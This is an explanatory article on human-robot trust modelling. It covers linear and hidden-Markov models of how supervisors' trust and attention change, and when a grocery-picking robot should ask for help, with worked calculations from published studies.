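# Modelling a Supervisor's Trust and Attention as Changing States: What Predicts Reliance on a Robot and Interruption of It

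## Trust, attention and reliance as quantities that change over time

A person supervising a robot watches it act on its own and takes over when it looks likely to fail, often while doing other work. *Assistance-Seeking in Human-Supervised Autonomy* (Mangalindan and Srivastava, 2024) gives the example of an orchard where a person and a robot both pick fruit, and the person must fill their own baskets while making sure the robot works properly. Taking over interrupts the person's own picking, but leaving the robot alone carries some risk that it spoils the job. The person faces this choice many times a day, and what they have already seen the robot do affects what they choose next.

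Engineers and psychologists have modelled such choices since the early 1990s. They usually assume that some state, such as the supervisor's level of trust in the robot, carries over from one choice to the next, and they write an equation for how each success or failure changes it. The equations are short, and most of the difficulty is in deciding what the numbers in them represent.

### Trust is an attitude, reliance is an act

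Mangalindan and Srivastava take their definition of trust from *Trust in Automation*, Lee and See's (2004) review of research on why people use automation badly. Trust is the attitude that an agent (here, the robot) will help someone achieve their goals "in a situation characterized by uncertainty and vulnerability". Other researchers had defined trust as a willingness to depend on someone, or as the act of depending on them. Lee and See sort these definitions using a scheme from social psychology, in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour as far as circumstances allow. They classify trust as an attitude and reliance as a behaviour.

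A supervisor relies on a robot when they let it carry out its attempt without taking over. They interrupt it when they take control while it is acting on its own and has not asked for help. Some robots can also stop and ask the supervisor to do the task by remote control. Taking over in response to such a request is not an interruption, because the supervisor has not overruled the robot.

A supervisor's reliance on a robot does not always reflect trust in it. Suppose the fruit picker is at the top of a ladder and thinks that the robot will probably bruise the next apple. Climbing down to stop it would take more time than the apple is worth, so the picker lets the robot carry on. An observer who recorded only behaviour would see reliance and might attribute it to trust. Lee and See describe the opposite case, in which operators trust an automatic system and intend to use it but do not have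 time to switch it on. Lack of time increases reliance in the orchard, where the robot runs unless someone stops it, and reduces it in Lee and See's case, where the automation stays off unless someone starts it, even if trust is the same in both. Self-confidence also affects reliance. In the studies that Lee and See review, operators with little trust in a system and high confidence in their own skill tend to prefer manual control.

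*Dynamic Human Trust Modeling of Autonomous Agents With Varying Capability and Strategy* (2024) warns that a measure of reliance may not capture trust, and uses questionnaires to measure trust itself. The two do tend to rise together. In *When To Seek Help* (2024), a study of a robot that can ask its supervisor for assistance, participants' median rating of their reliance rose roughly linearly with their trust rating, though reliance ratings varied more where trust was low. Both ratings came from a survey, however, and a person's rating of their own reliance is weaker evidence than a record of when they took over.

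Attention is harder to observe than reliance. Mangalindan and Srivastava had participants supervise a shelf-picking robot while doing a second task on a computer. Instead of measuring attention directly, they used performance on the second task to infer engagement, or how absorbed the supervisor was in that task. They take high engagement to mean less attention to the robot. That is a reasonable assumption if attention is limited, but supervisors can also score badly because they are tired or because the second task gets harder for a while. The last factor is task complexity, or how hard a trial is for the robot. An obstacle between the robot's arm and the object makes a trial complex, regardless of how the supervisor perceives it.

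Trust and reliance can each be too high or too low. Parasuraman and Riley (1997), in *Humans and Automation*, distinguish misuse, which is relying on automation when one should not, from disuse, which is failing to rely on it when one should. Lee and See mention the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, whose crew did not step in when the navigation system malfunctioned; the ship drifted off course for 24 hours and ran aground. They also mention paper mills where operators rejected automatic controllers and so lost much of the benefit. Misuse and disuse describe behaviour, while trust is an attitude, which is calibrated when it matches what the automation can do in the situation at hand. Lee and See call trust that exceeds this overtrust, and trust that falls short of it distrust. Kraus (2019), in *The more you know*, treats the absence of misuse and disuse as the outward sign of calibrated trust,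 but someone with an accurate opinion of a robot may still leave it to a job they should have taken over because they are too busy to look up. Comparing trust with capability directly is also difficult, because a trust rating out of ten and a success rate in per cent are on different scales.

### The equation

The models take their form from control engineering. A state is a quantity that sums up the past well enough to predict what comes next. The water level in a leaking tank is a state, because anyone who knows the current level and how much water is about to be added can predict the next level without knowing the earlier ones. The water added at each step is the input, and a reading from a gauge on the side is a measurement. Process noise disturbs the level itself, as rain would, while measurement noise disturbs only the reading, so the two kinds of error need separate treatment.

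For a supervisor, the state is trust and the input is whatever just happened: a success, a failure, a request for help. The measurement might be a rating from 0 to 10. A phone call that sours the person's mood, and their view of the robot with it, counts as process noise. A 7 from someone who could as easily have pressed 6 is measurement noise. In its simplest form the model has two lines:

next trust = a × present trust + b + process noise

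rating = present trust + measurement noise

The persistence coefficient a is the fraction of present trust that carries over to the next step, and in these models it is between 0 and 1. The term b is the event's effect on trust. Engineers call a model of this kind a linear dynamical system. Engagement can have an equation of the same form, with its own a and b.

Some invented numbers show how the equation behaves. Let a = 0.9 and b = 0.5, let the same event recur at every step, and ignore the noise. A supervisor who starts with a trust of 2 moves to 0.9 × 2 + 0.5 = 2.3, then to 2.57, then to 2.81. A supervisor who starts at 8 moves to 7.7, then 7.43, then 7.19. Both are heading for 5, since 0.9 × 5 + 0.5 = 5 and a supervisor who reaches 5 stays there. This is the resting level. Setting next trust equal to present trust gives the general formula:

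resting level = b / (1 − a)

Here that is 0.5 / 0.1 = 5.

The distance from the resting level shrinks by the factor a at each step, so a fraction aⁿ of it remains after n steps. With a = 0.9, half remains when 0.9ⁿ = 0.5, which gives a half-life of n = ln 0.5 / ln 0.9, or about 6.6 steps. The supervisor who began 3 points below the resting level is still 1.6 points below it after six steps and 1.4 below after seven. The half-life depends only on a and rises steeply as a approaches 1. It is about 69 steps at a = 0.99 but less than half a step at a = 0.2, where only a fifth of the distance remains after one step. A step in these models is usually one trial, so the half-life is measured in attempts by the robot, not minutes.

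Lee and See describe a time-series analysis in which a first-order equation of this kind could account for changes in operators' trust. A fault's effect on trust is largest immediately and then fades exponentially. They connect the speed of fading to calibration. If a robot's gripper breaks, its capability drops immediately, but the trust of a supervisor with a = 0.9 takes six or seven trials to fall halfway to the new appropriate level. The supervisor overtrusts the robot during those trials, and a better attitude at the start would not have prevented this.

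### Why a positive push can lower trust

It is tempting to read the sign of b as the direction in which an event moves trust. That is wrong, and the mistake is easy to make with a table of fitted coefficients. Subtracting present trust from both sides of the equation, again without noise, gives

change in trust = (1 − a) × (resting level − present trust)

so an event raises trust when trust is below that event's resting level and lowers it when trust is above. Real models give each kind of event its own b, and therefore its own resting level. With a = 0.9 and three invented pushes, the results are:

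| Event | Push b | Resting level | Next trust, starting from 3 | Next trust, starting from 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 0.8 | 8 | 3.5 | 7.1 |
| Request for help | 0.5 | 5 | 3.2 | 6.8 |
| Failure | 0.1 | 1 | 2.8 | 6.4 |

All three pushes are positive, but the failure still lowers trust in both columns. The request for help raises the doubtful supervisor's trust and lowers the trusting supervisor's, so the claim that requests build trust would be true only of the doubtful supervisor.

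The sign of b also depends on where the scale's zero is. Relabelling the same scale to run from −5 to 5 lowers every push by 5 × (1 − a) = 0.5, although nobody's trust has changed. Success now has a push of 0.3, a request for help 0, and a failure −0.4. The differences between the pushes and the order of the resting levels are the same on both scales, so they are safer to interpret than the sign of b.

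When events vary, trust fluctuates around a weighted average. If the robot in the table succeeds on 80% of trials and fails on the rest, the average push is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.66, and trust settles around 6.6. From there, a failure lowers trust to 6.04 and a success raises it to 6.74, so a failure changes trust four times as much as a success does. Because failures are rare, trust can settle only if each failure lowers it by more than each success raises it, so the imbalance alone doesn't show that this supervisor judges failures harshly.

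Williams, Chapman and colleagues (2025) point out in *Trust Modeling and Estimation in Human-Autonomy Interactions* that linear models in which a single performance score drives trust respond symmetrically to good and bad performance, and so may not fit people whose trust falls quickly and returns slowly. Separate pushes for success and failure meet only part of this objection, because the same a still determines how fast trust approaches either resting level. The equation also does not keep trust between 0 and 10, so an event with a large enough push has a resting level outside that range.

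### Following a state that nobody can see

Many studies have asked participants to rate their trust once, after the experiment. *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming* (2020) notes that researchers have found more than two dozen factors that influence this "snapshot" trust, while only a few studies have examined how trust changes as people work with a robot. *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (2021) illustrates the limits of a single rating with two agents whose trust is the same at one moment but changes differently over time.

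Under this equation, two supervisors can give the same final rating and still respond differently to what the robot does next. If one has a = 0.9 and b = 0.5 and the other has a = 0.5 and b = 2.5, both have a resting level of 5. If both are at that level when the robot does something whose resting level is 1 for both of them, the first supervisor's trust drops to 4.6 and the second's to 3. This difference can't be predicted from the final rating, because one number can't determine the starting level, the persistence and the push all at once. Separating the two kinds of noise also requires a series of ratings. When a = 0.9, a one-point disturbance to trust itself leaves 0.9 of a point in the next trial and about half a point six or seven trials later, whereas a one-point slip in a rating has no effect on the next rating.

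*Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming* cites earlier work in which the average person's trust stabilised over repeated interactions, in a way that a first-order linear model could describe. Individuals could still differ widely from this average. Some people's trust might hardly change while other people's changes sharply with every failure, so each person's trust still needs to be followed separately.

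Asking for a trust rating after every trial would supply the series, but Williams and colleagues observe that frequent or demanding self-reports can disrupt the interaction under study, and a fruit picker will not fill in a scale after every apple. Researchers therefore use a filter, an algorithm that predicts a hidden state and then corrects the prediction with each new observation. Say the current estimate of trust is 6 and the robot succeeds, with a = 0.9 and a push of 0.8. The prediction is 0.9 × 6 + 0.8 = 6.2. The supervisor then gives a rating of 5, which is 1.2 lower. How far the estimate should move towards the rating depends on how reliable the prediction and the rating are. If the variance of the prediction error is 0.25 and the variance of the measurement noise is 0.75, the correct weight on the difference is 0.25 / (0.25 + 0.75), or one quarter, and the new estimate is 6.2 − 0.3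 = 5.9. This is the Kalman filter, the standard choice when the equations are linear and the noise is Gaussian (bell-shaped).

Without ratings, the filter has to use the supervisor's decisions to rely on the robot or interrupt it. These are yes-or-no observations, which do not fit the arithmetic above, so Mangalindan and Srivastava use a particle filter. It keeps many guesses about the hidden state, moves each one forward in time with the equation, and then gives more weight to the guesses that made the observed decision likely. For example, suppose trust is either 3 or 8, with equal weight on each, and the supervisor relies on the robot with probability 0.6 at the lower level and 0.9 at the higher. An interruption then has probability 0.4 at the lower level and 0.1 at the higher, so observing one changes the weights to 80% and 20%, and the average estimate falls from 5.5 to 4. If the supervisor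 had relied on the robot, the weights would have become 40% and 60%, and the estimate would have risen only to 6. When interruptions are rarer than reliance, each one changes the estimate more.

If the picker on the ladder is so busy that they would rely on the robot with probability 0.95 at a trust of 3 and 0.97 at a trust of 8, their reliance is almost no evidence of how much they trust it. A filter that didn't account for the ladder would keep using 0.6 and 0.9, and would raise its trust estimate a little further with every apple the picker ignored. This is a good reason to estimate engagement alongside trust.

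Some models allow trust only a few levels, perhaps just high and low, instead of treating it as a continuous number. They replace the equation with probabilities of moving between levels after each event. When the supervisor's actions are the only evidence of the level, and the robot must use that evidence to choose its own actions, engineers call this a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. The model in *When To Seek Help* has two levels, each with its own probability of reliance, and averages the two according to how probable it is that trust is high. With invented reliance probabilities of 0.95 and 0.6, and a 70% chance that trust is high, the predicted chance of reliance is 0.7 × 0.95 + 0.3 × 0.6, or about 85%. Two-level models are closely related to linear ones. If an event turns low trust into high with probability u and high into low with probability d, then the probability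 of high trust follows the linear equation exactly, with a = 1 − u − d and b = u. *Planning for Automated Vehicles with Human Trust* (2021) starts with a linear model, fitted with Gaussian noise to drivers' ratings, and presents the result as tables of the chance of moving from any level between 1 and 7 to any other. Discrete levels allow an event to affect a trusting supervisor quite differently from a doubtful one, which a single a and b cannot do, but they require more data. An unconstrained table for seven levels has 42 probabilities to estimate for every kind of event, whereas the linear model needs only one extra number, the size of the push.

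## The simulated pasteurisation plant: the first time-series models of trust

John Lee and Neville Moray published the first of these models in the journal *Ergonomics* in 1992. Their participants ran a simulated pasteurisation plant with two pumps and a heater, each of which they could set to automatic or manual control. According to *Toward quantifying trust dynamics*, participants completed 10 training trials and 50 experimental trials over three days, and rated their trust on a 10-point scale after every trial.

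On trials 26 and 40, a pump developed a fault. It kept running but did not deliver the amount the operator had set. The size of the fault varied randomly around an average of 15, 20, 30 or 35%. Trust rose slightly while the pump was reliable and fell sharply after each fault.

### How fast trust falls and recovers

Raeth and Reising (1998), in *Building the LEM2\*R3 Model of Pilot Trust and Dynamic Workload Allocation*, a US Air Force report, give the equation that Lee and Moray fitted. With the coefficients multiplied out, it is:

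trust now = 0.570 × previous trust − 0.740 × fault now + 0.296 × previous fault + 0.062 × performance now − 0.013 × previous performance

Performance is a percentage of the best result the operator and the plant could achieve together. The fault terms code the four fault sizes as 1 to 4, so an increase from 15% to 20% lowers trust by 0.74 points, the same as an increase from 20% to 30%, although the second increase is twice as large.

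The persistence coefficient is 0.57, but a fault's effect fades faster than that figure suggests. A fault of the largest size lowers trust by 4 × 0.74 = 2.96 points. If it lasts one trial, persistence alone would leave trust 1.69 points down on the next. The lagged fault term adds back 4 × 0.296 = 1.18, which leaves a loss of only 0.50. After that the loss shrinks by the usual factor of 0.57 per trial. A fault that continues has a different course, because each trial brings a new loss while the old ones fade:

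| Trials since the fault began | Loss of trust, one-trial fault | Loss of trust, continuing fault |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.96 | 2.96 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 3.46 |
| 2 | 0.29 | 3.75 |
| 3 | 0.16 | 3.91 |
| Long run | 0 | 4.13 |

These figures leave out the further loss of trust that occurs when the fault reduces production. A 20-point drop in performance for one trial lowers trust by another 1.24 points, and 0.45 points of that loss remain on the next trial. Poor production therefore has a proportionally more lasting effect on trust than the fault itself.

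Raeth and Reising asked Moray why the equation went back only one trial. He replied that adding earlier trials did not improve the fit, and concluded that people in this experiment did not use more than "one back". Operators' trust could still reflect older faults, because previous trust, which is in the equation, already contains a trace of them.

The equation is less convincing about how trust recovers. Because it is linear, it predicts that repairing a long-standing fault restores trust as fast as the fault removed it, with 2.96 of the 4.13 lost points returning on the first good trial. Gao and Lee (2006), in *Extending the Decision Field Theory to Model Operators' Reliance on Automation*, say that trust in the 1992 experiment did not fully recover when the pump became more reliable. The equation also works better for changes in trust than for the level of trust. With no faults and performance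 at 100%, it predicts that trust settles at 11.4, above the top of the rating scale.

The experiment also did not test any fault larger than 35%. Raeth and Reising wanted to apply the equation to fighter pilots, whose decision aids can fail completely, so they added a code 5 for a total failure, or 100% fault. Lee advised them that code 5 would more likely extrapolate to a 45% fault. They kept 100% but acknowledged that no experimental data supported it.

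### Confidence in one's own control

Predicting trust does not yet predict whether operators will use the automation. In 1994 Lee and Moray published a second model, which added the operators' confidence in their own manual control. Raeth and Reising give this equation too. In words:

automatic control now = φ × previous automatic control + A₁ × (trust − self-confidence) + A₂ × individual bias + noise

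Automatic control is the percentage of the work that the operator leaves to the automation. Individual bias is how willing the person is to use automation in general, and φ is a coefficient for how much behaviour persists. Trust has its own lag, and because behaviour also persists, an operator's choices can lag behind their attitudes.

The 1994 paper has the same title as Lee's 1992 doctoral dissertation, *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation*, which reports four experiments with a simulated plant. In the second, a model of this kind explained 60.9 to 86.5% of the variance in how much operators used the automatic controllers. The third gave similar results with different faults, and showed that the individual biases corresponded to operators' general attitudes towards automation. Without that correspondence, the separate bias for each person might only be absorbing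 whatever the model failed to explain. The percentages still overstate what trust and self-confidence contribute, because previous use alone will predict present use well if people rarely change their settings.

Reliance can change while trust stays the same, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose φ = 0.6, A₁ = 0.8, the individual bias adds 20 points, and there is no noise. An operator rates trust at 70 out of 100 and self-confidence at 50, so use of automatic control settles at (0.8 × 20 + 20) / 0.4 = 90%. Training then makes the operator better at running the pumps by hand, and self-confidence rises to 70. Trust is still 70, so the difference between the two is now zero. Use falls to 0.6 × 90 + 20 = 74% on the next trial, then to 64% and 59%, and gradually approaches 50%.

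Operators can also fail to switch when they should. In a conference paper, *Operators' reliance on automation during the control of a semi-automatic process*, Lee and Moray (1992) report that very few operators switched to automatic control when disturbances made the plant hard to control manually. Those who stayed with manual control did so even when it led to a catastrophic failure, which is a serious case of disuse. Operators did switch to manual control when faults made automatic control impossible. A single φ applies equally in both directions, so it cannot produce this difference by itself. The comparison is uneven, though, because operators whose automation no longer worked had little choice.

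The equation also describes individual behaviour poorly. Gao and Lee note that operators seldom used automatic control for only part of a trial. They tended to use it throughout when their trust exceeded their self-confidence, and not at all when their trust was lower. A prediction of 59% may describe the average of many trials, but in any one trial the operator would probably use automatic control either 0% or 100% of the time.

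### Preference that builds up to a threshold

Gao and Lee's model produces these all-or-nothing choices. It extends decision field theory, Busemeyer and Townsend's 1993 account of how people deliberate. In that theory, someone choosing between two options thinks about one possible outcome after another, and each thought moves their preference towards one option. They decide when the preference reaches a threshold. The original theory covers a single decision, but Gao and Lee needed to model a series in which each choice affects what the operator sees next.

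They begin with the operator's beliefs about how capable the automation is and how capable they are themselves. When information is available, each belief moves part of the way towards the true capability at every step. Trust and self-confidence then follow the beliefs:

next trust = (1 − s) × present trust + s × belief about the automation + noise

next self-confidence = (1 − s) × present self-confidence + s × belief about manual control + noise

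preference = trust − self-confidence

Here 1 − s is the persistence coefficient. Gao and Lee set s to 0.5, a value they took from the 1992 study. An operator using automatic control switches to manual only when preference falls below −θ, and an operator using manual control switches back only when it rises above θ. Between these thresholds, operators stay in their current mode. If θ is 0.27, Gao and Lee's value, two operators who both have a trust of 0.8 and a self-confidence of 0.7 can stay in different modes indefinitely because they started in different modes.

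The gap between the thresholds also delays a justified switch. Suppose an operator is using automatic control with a preference of 0.3 when the automation's capability drops, so that preference will eventually settle at −0.3. With s = 0.5, perfect information and no noise, preference moves to 0, −0.15, −0.225, −0.263 and −0.281. The operator takes over at the fifth step, although manual control has been the better choice since the first. If the automation then recovers, preference needs five more steps to pass 0.27. With noise, identical operators will switch at different times.

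Gao and Lee tested the model against data from an earlier experiment by Katrina See, in which 24 people ran a simulated orange juice plant. Some heard a continuous sound linked to the state of the plant, while the others heard unrelated noise. Faults affected automatic control in some trials and manual control in others. Across four conditions, the model accounted for 74 to 79% of the variance in how operators divided their time between the two modes. It also followed average trust ratings fairly closely, with correlations between 0.73 and 0.90. It followed self-confidence less consistently. In one condition the correlation was only 0.47, largely because one participant abruptly lost confidence when a fault began.

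Gao and Lee chose some parameter values by searching for a good fit to these same data, so the percentages do not show how well the model would predict new operators. Their experiments with the parameters are more informative. In the condition where the model accounted for 79% of the variance, setting the threshold θ to zero reduced this to 6%, because simulated operators kept switching back and forth within a trial. Setting s to 1, which removed the persistence of trust and self-confidence, reduced it only to 77%. This suggests that the threshold, more than slow-moving trust, explains why these operators kept to one mode. It does not show that memory is unimportant, because the simulated operators' beliefs still lagged behind events when s was 1.

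In the simulations, the chance of using automatic control also follows an S-shaped curve as trust rises relative to self-confidence. When the two are equal, the chance is about 61%, which reflects a bias towards automation. It rises to about 95% when trust exceeds self-confidence by 0.5, and another 0.5 adds only about four percentage points. A change in trust therefore most affects operators who are nearly undecided.

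Operators are sometimes slow to switch because they lack information. An operator who ignores a radar display's advice can still watch the display, but one who runs a pump by hand cannot see how well the automatic controller would have done. When Gao and Lee simulated both kinds of automation, operators returned sooner to the kind they could always observe. Gao and Lee suggest that this lack of information may be why trust did not fully recover in the 1992 experiment, but that remains a hypothesis because their comparison used simulated operators. A supervisor who interrupts a robot would face the same difficulty, since they do not learn whether it would have succeeded.

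### Trust and self-confidence together

Subtracting self-confidence from trust treats an operator who rates trust at 90 and self-confidence at 80 the same as one who rates them at 30 and 20. Raeth and Reising observe that a single weight on the difference assumes that the two balance each other, and they propose separate weights. Even with separate weights, a point of trust would have the same effect regardless of the operator's self-confidence.

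Katherine Williams's master's thesis at Purdue University, *Cognitive Modeling for Human-Automation Interaction*, models trust and self-confidence as coupled hidden states in a POMDP, so the effect of one can depend on the level of the other. If each state has two levels, for example, there are four combinations, and each can have its own probability of reliance and its own probabilities of changing to another combination. Williams inferred the states from 340 participants' decisions and self-reports, and found that their decisions to rely on the automation did depend on the combination of trust and self-confidence.

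*Toward quantifying trust dynamics* provides experimental evidence that people's own performance also affects their trust. In the experiment, 75 participants tried to recognise pictures they had seen before, first alone and then with advice from an automated aid. Correct advice raised trust more when participants had got the answer wrong by themselves. The 1992 equation has no term for this, because its performance measure combines the operator and the plant.

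Few models have tracked self-confidence and trust together. A table of earlier work in Jeevanandam and Jain (2025), *A Hybrid Dynamic Model for Predicting Human Cognition and Reliance*, lists only two that do, Gao and Lee's and a 2023 model by Williams and others. Jeevanandam and Jain's own model, of drivers who switch automation on and off at thresholds, tracks trust, perceived risk and workload instead. They asked drivers to rate their ability before the main drive but did not model this self-rating as a changing state.

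### Attention without a state of its own

Neither of Lee and Moray's models includes the operator's attention as a state, and neither does Gao and Lee's. Lee's fourth experiment showed that operators monitored automation more often when they didn't trust it. Muir and Moray also found that operators monitored automation less the more they trusted it, so those who trust it most are the least likely to notice a fault promptly.

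The 1992 equation does not account for this. It subtracts 2.96 points for the largest fault whether the operator is watching the pump or looking at the heater. An operator who has not noticed the fault would have no reason to lower their trust unless they could see a loss of production. Their continued trust would then keep them from checking the pump, so the fault could go unnoticed for longer. Gao and Lee acknowledge that attention varies, but they include the variation in noise that is independent from one step to the next. An operator absorbed in another job may instead be inattentive for many trials in a row.

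## A grocery robot supervised with full attention

A trust model can more safely omit attention when supervisors have only one task. In *Trust-Aware Assistance Seeking in Human-Supervised Autonomy* (earlier titled *When To Seek Help*), Mangalindan, Rovira and Srivastava (2024) had people supervise a simulated robot that collects objects from grocery shelves, with no second task. The dual-task study by Mangalindan and Srivastava uses the same kind of robot, so the single-task results also serve as a baseline for it.

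### The task and its scoring

The robot is a mobile base with an arm, a gripper and a bin. The supervisor's screen shows three live views of the scene and a window for the robot's messages. In each trial, the robot either attempts to collect one object or asks the supervisor to collect it by remote control with a joystick. The supervisor can also interrupt an attempt and take over with the joystick. An attempt fails if the robot hits something or does not get the object safely into the bin.

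A trial was hard (high complexity) if an obstacle blocked the arm's path to the object, and easy (low complexity) otherwise. The robot's attempts succeeded with probability 0.97 in easy trials and 0.75 in hard ones. It asked for help at random, in 10% of easy trials and 33% of hard ones, regardless of what had happened earlier. This is a strength of the design, because a real robot would probably ask more often when it had been struggling, and a change in the supervisor's trust might then come from the struggling rather than the request.

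Thirty-nine students took part for about an hour each and received $15. They first watched a video of the robot and learned that it could usually recognise a complex trial, would adjust to it, and might sometimes ask for help. After practising, they completed 71 trials, 41 easy and 30 hard. Mangalindan and colleagues excluded six participants for reasons such as repeatedly checking their phones or being unable to follow the instructions. The estimates therefore come from 33 people who paid attention, and may not apply to less attentive supervisors.

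Participants had to maximise a score:

| Robot | Supervisor | Outcome | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts the task | Relies on it | Success | +3 |
| Attempts the task | Relies on it | Failure | −4 |
| Attempts the task | Interrupts | Supervisor collects the object | 0 |
| Asks for help | Helps | Supervisor collects the object | +1 |

In the last two rows, the supervisor does the same joystick work but earns a point only if the robot asked. The scoring thus penalises interruptions when the robot could have asked instead.

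### When to interrupt and when to ask

The scoring determines how doubtful a supervisor must be before an interruption makes sense. If the supervisor thinks an attempt will succeed with probability p, relying on it is worth

3p − 4(1 − p) = 7p − 4

points on average, while interrupting is worth 0. The supervisor should therefore interrupt only if p is below 4/7, or about 57%. Hard attempts succeeded 75% of the time. A supervisor who knew this, and could not tell good attempts from bad ones in advance, should never have interrupted. Participants in fact interrupted 18.5% of hard attempts and 0.6% of easy ones.

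Many of those interruptions were disuse when judged by the score, but they were not necessarily unreasonable. A supervisor who doesn't know the success rate has to estimate it. If they start by treating every success rate as equally likely, then after s successes and f failures in hard trials, they should estimate the probability of another success as (s + 1) / (s + f + 2). This is 1/2 after two successes and two failures, which justifies interrupting, and 7/10 after six successes and two failures, which does not. A supervisor who starts interrupting after unlucky early trials will see few further attempts, and so may never learn that the robot is better than those trials suggested.

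In a hard trial, the robot's best choice depends on how likely the particular supervisor is to interrupt. An attempt is worth 0.75 × 3 − 0.25 × 4 = 1.25 points on average if the supervisor relies on the robot and 0 if they interrupt, so its expected value is 1.25r, where r is the probability of reliance. Asking for help is always worth 1 point, so it is better when r is below 1/1.25 = 0.80. In an easy trial, an attempt that the supervisor relies on is worth 2.79 points, so asking is better only when r is below 0.36. The robot should therefore almost never ask for help with an easy object.

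### Two levels of trust

To predict that, Mangalindan and colleagues fitted their two-level model of trust, an input-output hidden Markov model. The inputs are the robot's action, the complexity of the trial and its outcome, which determine the probability that trust changes level before the next trial. The output is the supervisor's decision, whose probability depends on the level of trust and the complexity of the trial. To fit the model, the Baum-Welch algorithm starts with guesses for these probabilities. It uses them to estimate how likely trust was to be high in each trial, re-estimates the probabilities from the result, and repeats these two steps until the probabilities barely change. The fitting used only what the robot and the supervisors did, not what supervisors said about their trust.

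The model estimates a probability of 0.82 that a supervisor begins with high trust. Supervisors almost always relied on the robot in easy trials, with probability 1.00 when trust was high and 0.97 when it was low. Trust made a large difference in hard trials, where the probability was 0.94 when trust was high (standard error 0.02) and 0.43 when it was low (standard error 0.15). The standard error indicates how far an estimate might be off because of limited data. The gap of 0.51 is more than three times its standard error, so the data support a real difference between the two trust levels.

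Easy trials say very little about trust, because supervisors rely on the robot either way. An interruption in a hard trial is much more informative. If the probability of high trust was 0.82 beforehand, it drops to 0.82 × 0.06 / (0.82 × 0.06 + 0.18 × 0.57), or about 0.32, once the supervisor interrupts. The overall interruption rate of 18.5% also implies that trust was low in about a quarter of hard attempts, which leaves few data on what happens to low trust. The estimates of how trust changes reflect this. Each cell gives the probability that trust is high in the next trial, with its standard error in brackets:

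| What happens | If trust is high now | If trust is low now |
|---|---|---|
| Easy trial, success | 1.00 (0.04) | 0.00 (0.09) |
| Easy trial, failure or interruption | 0.29 (0.19) | 0.00 (0.56) |
| Easy trial, request for help | 1.00 (0.11) | 0.00 (0.34) |
| Hard trial, success | 1.00 (0.04) | 0.64 (0.27) |
| Hard trial, failure or interruption | 0.67 (0.07) | 0.12 (0.30) |
| Hard trial, request for help | 1.00 (0.06) | 0.13 (0.17) |

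The brackets are only a rough guide where an estimate is exactly 0 or 1, because the true probability can differ from it in only one direction.

Only hard successes repair trust. This is the best-supported low-trust result, since the estimate of 0.64 is more than two standard errors above zero. It makes sense because even a doubtful supervisor expects the robot to manage an easy object, so another easy success gives them no reason to change their mind. The results for failures are consistent with this, as an easy failure destroys high trust with probability 0.71 and a hard one with probability 0.33, though easy failures were rare, at about one per participant.

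Mangalindan and colleagues also conclude that asking for help in hard trials can increase trust, perhaps because supervisors see the robot as careful. The evidence for this is weak. The estimate of 0.13 is smaller than its standard error and nearly the same as the 0.12 estimated for a failure or interruption, which nobody would take as evidence that failures repair trust. The data are equally consistent with a small benefit from asking and with no benefit. There is better evidence that asking does no harm when trust is already high.

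An earlier pilot shows how unstable these estimates are. Mangalindan, Rovira and Srivastava, in *On Trust-aware Assistance-seeking in Human-Supervised Autonomy*, fitted the same kind of model to nine people. Reliance in hard trials was almost identical, at 0.95 with high trust and 0.46 with low. The changes in trust were very different:

| Hard trials | Pilot, 9 people | Main study, 33 people |
|---|---|---|
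| Success repairs low trust | 1.00 | 0.64 |
| Failure or interruption destroys high trust | 1.00 | 0.33 |
| Request repairs low trust | 0.44 | 0.13 |

The robot succeeded in 83% of hard attempts in the pilot and 75% in the larger study, and the scoring also differed, so the two studies need not agree exactly. Still, all three estimates are lower in the larger study, and the two that were exactly 1.00 in the pilot are now well below it, as one would expect if the pilot estimates were partly noise.

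The model treats every interruption as a bad experience, on the grounds that the supervisor expected a failure. Supervisors who interrupt never see whether the robot would have failed, but the model changes their trust as though it had. If interruptions and failures have different effects, the estimate of 0.33 mixes the two. Estimating the effects separately would need more data, but it would show whether interrupting in itself lowers supervisors' trust.

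The model also uses the same probabilities for all participants. In the pilot, Mangalindan and colleagues noticed that some participants lost trust easily and often interrupted even in easy trials, which the pooled estimates could not capture. If some people interrupt out of habit and others rarely interrupt, a two-level model will tend to place the habitual interrupters in the low trust level and the others in the high one. A lasting difference between people will then appear as a persistent state of trust. The estimated changes in level are evidence against this being the full explanation, but it could account for part of the gap between 0.94 and 0.43.

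### The policy, and what planning adds

Mangalindan and colleagues used these estimates to compute when the robot should ask for help. They treated the choice as a POMDP, in which the robot's belief is the probability b that trust is high. Each action has an immediate value in points and also changes the robot's belief for the next trial. The method starts with a rough value for every possible belief. It then repeatedly replaces each value with that of the best action, counting the immediate points and the value of the beliefs that may follow, until the values stop changing. Points count for 1% less with each trial of delay.

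Under the resulting policy, the robot always attempts easy trials. It attempts hard ones only if b is above about 0.73, and otherwise asks for help.

A much shorter calculation gives almost the same threshold. The probability that the supervisor relies on a hard attempt is

0.94b + 0.43(1 − b) = 0.43 + 0.51b

and an attempt is worth more than a request when this exceeds 0.80. That happens when b is above 0.37/0.51, or about 0.725. A robot that cared only about the current trial would therefore behave almost exactly like one that planned ahead.

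The reason is that attempts and requests have similar effects on future trust near the threshold. If trust is low, the probability that a hard attempt restores it combines all the ways the trial can go:

0.43 × (0.75 × 0.64 + 0.25 × 0.12) + 0.57 × 0.12 = 0.29

A request restores low trust with probability 0.13. If trust is high, an attempt lowers it with probability 0.10, while a request does not change it. At b = 0.73, the average belief after the trial is 0.74 if the robot makes an attempt and 0.77 if it makes a request, a difference too small to change the decision much.

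This calculation also casts doubt on Mangalindan and colleagues' explanation of the policy, which is that the robot asks for help when trust is low in order to build it. Taken at face value, their estimates mean that an attempt is more than twice as likely as a request to restore low trust, despite the interruptions. The robot asks because a request earns 1 point on the current trial, while an attempt under low trust earns only 1.25 × 0.43 = 0.54.

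Planning mattered more in the pilot. An attempt earned 2 points for success and lost 3 for failure, so one that the supervisor relied on was worth 1.15 points and the one-step threshold would have been about 0.84, whereas the full calculation gave 0.75. According to the pilot's estimates, a hard success always restored trust, which made it worth risking an attempt that was likely to lose points now. Whether planning ahead is worthwhile thus depends on the estimates for low trust, which are the least certain part of the model.

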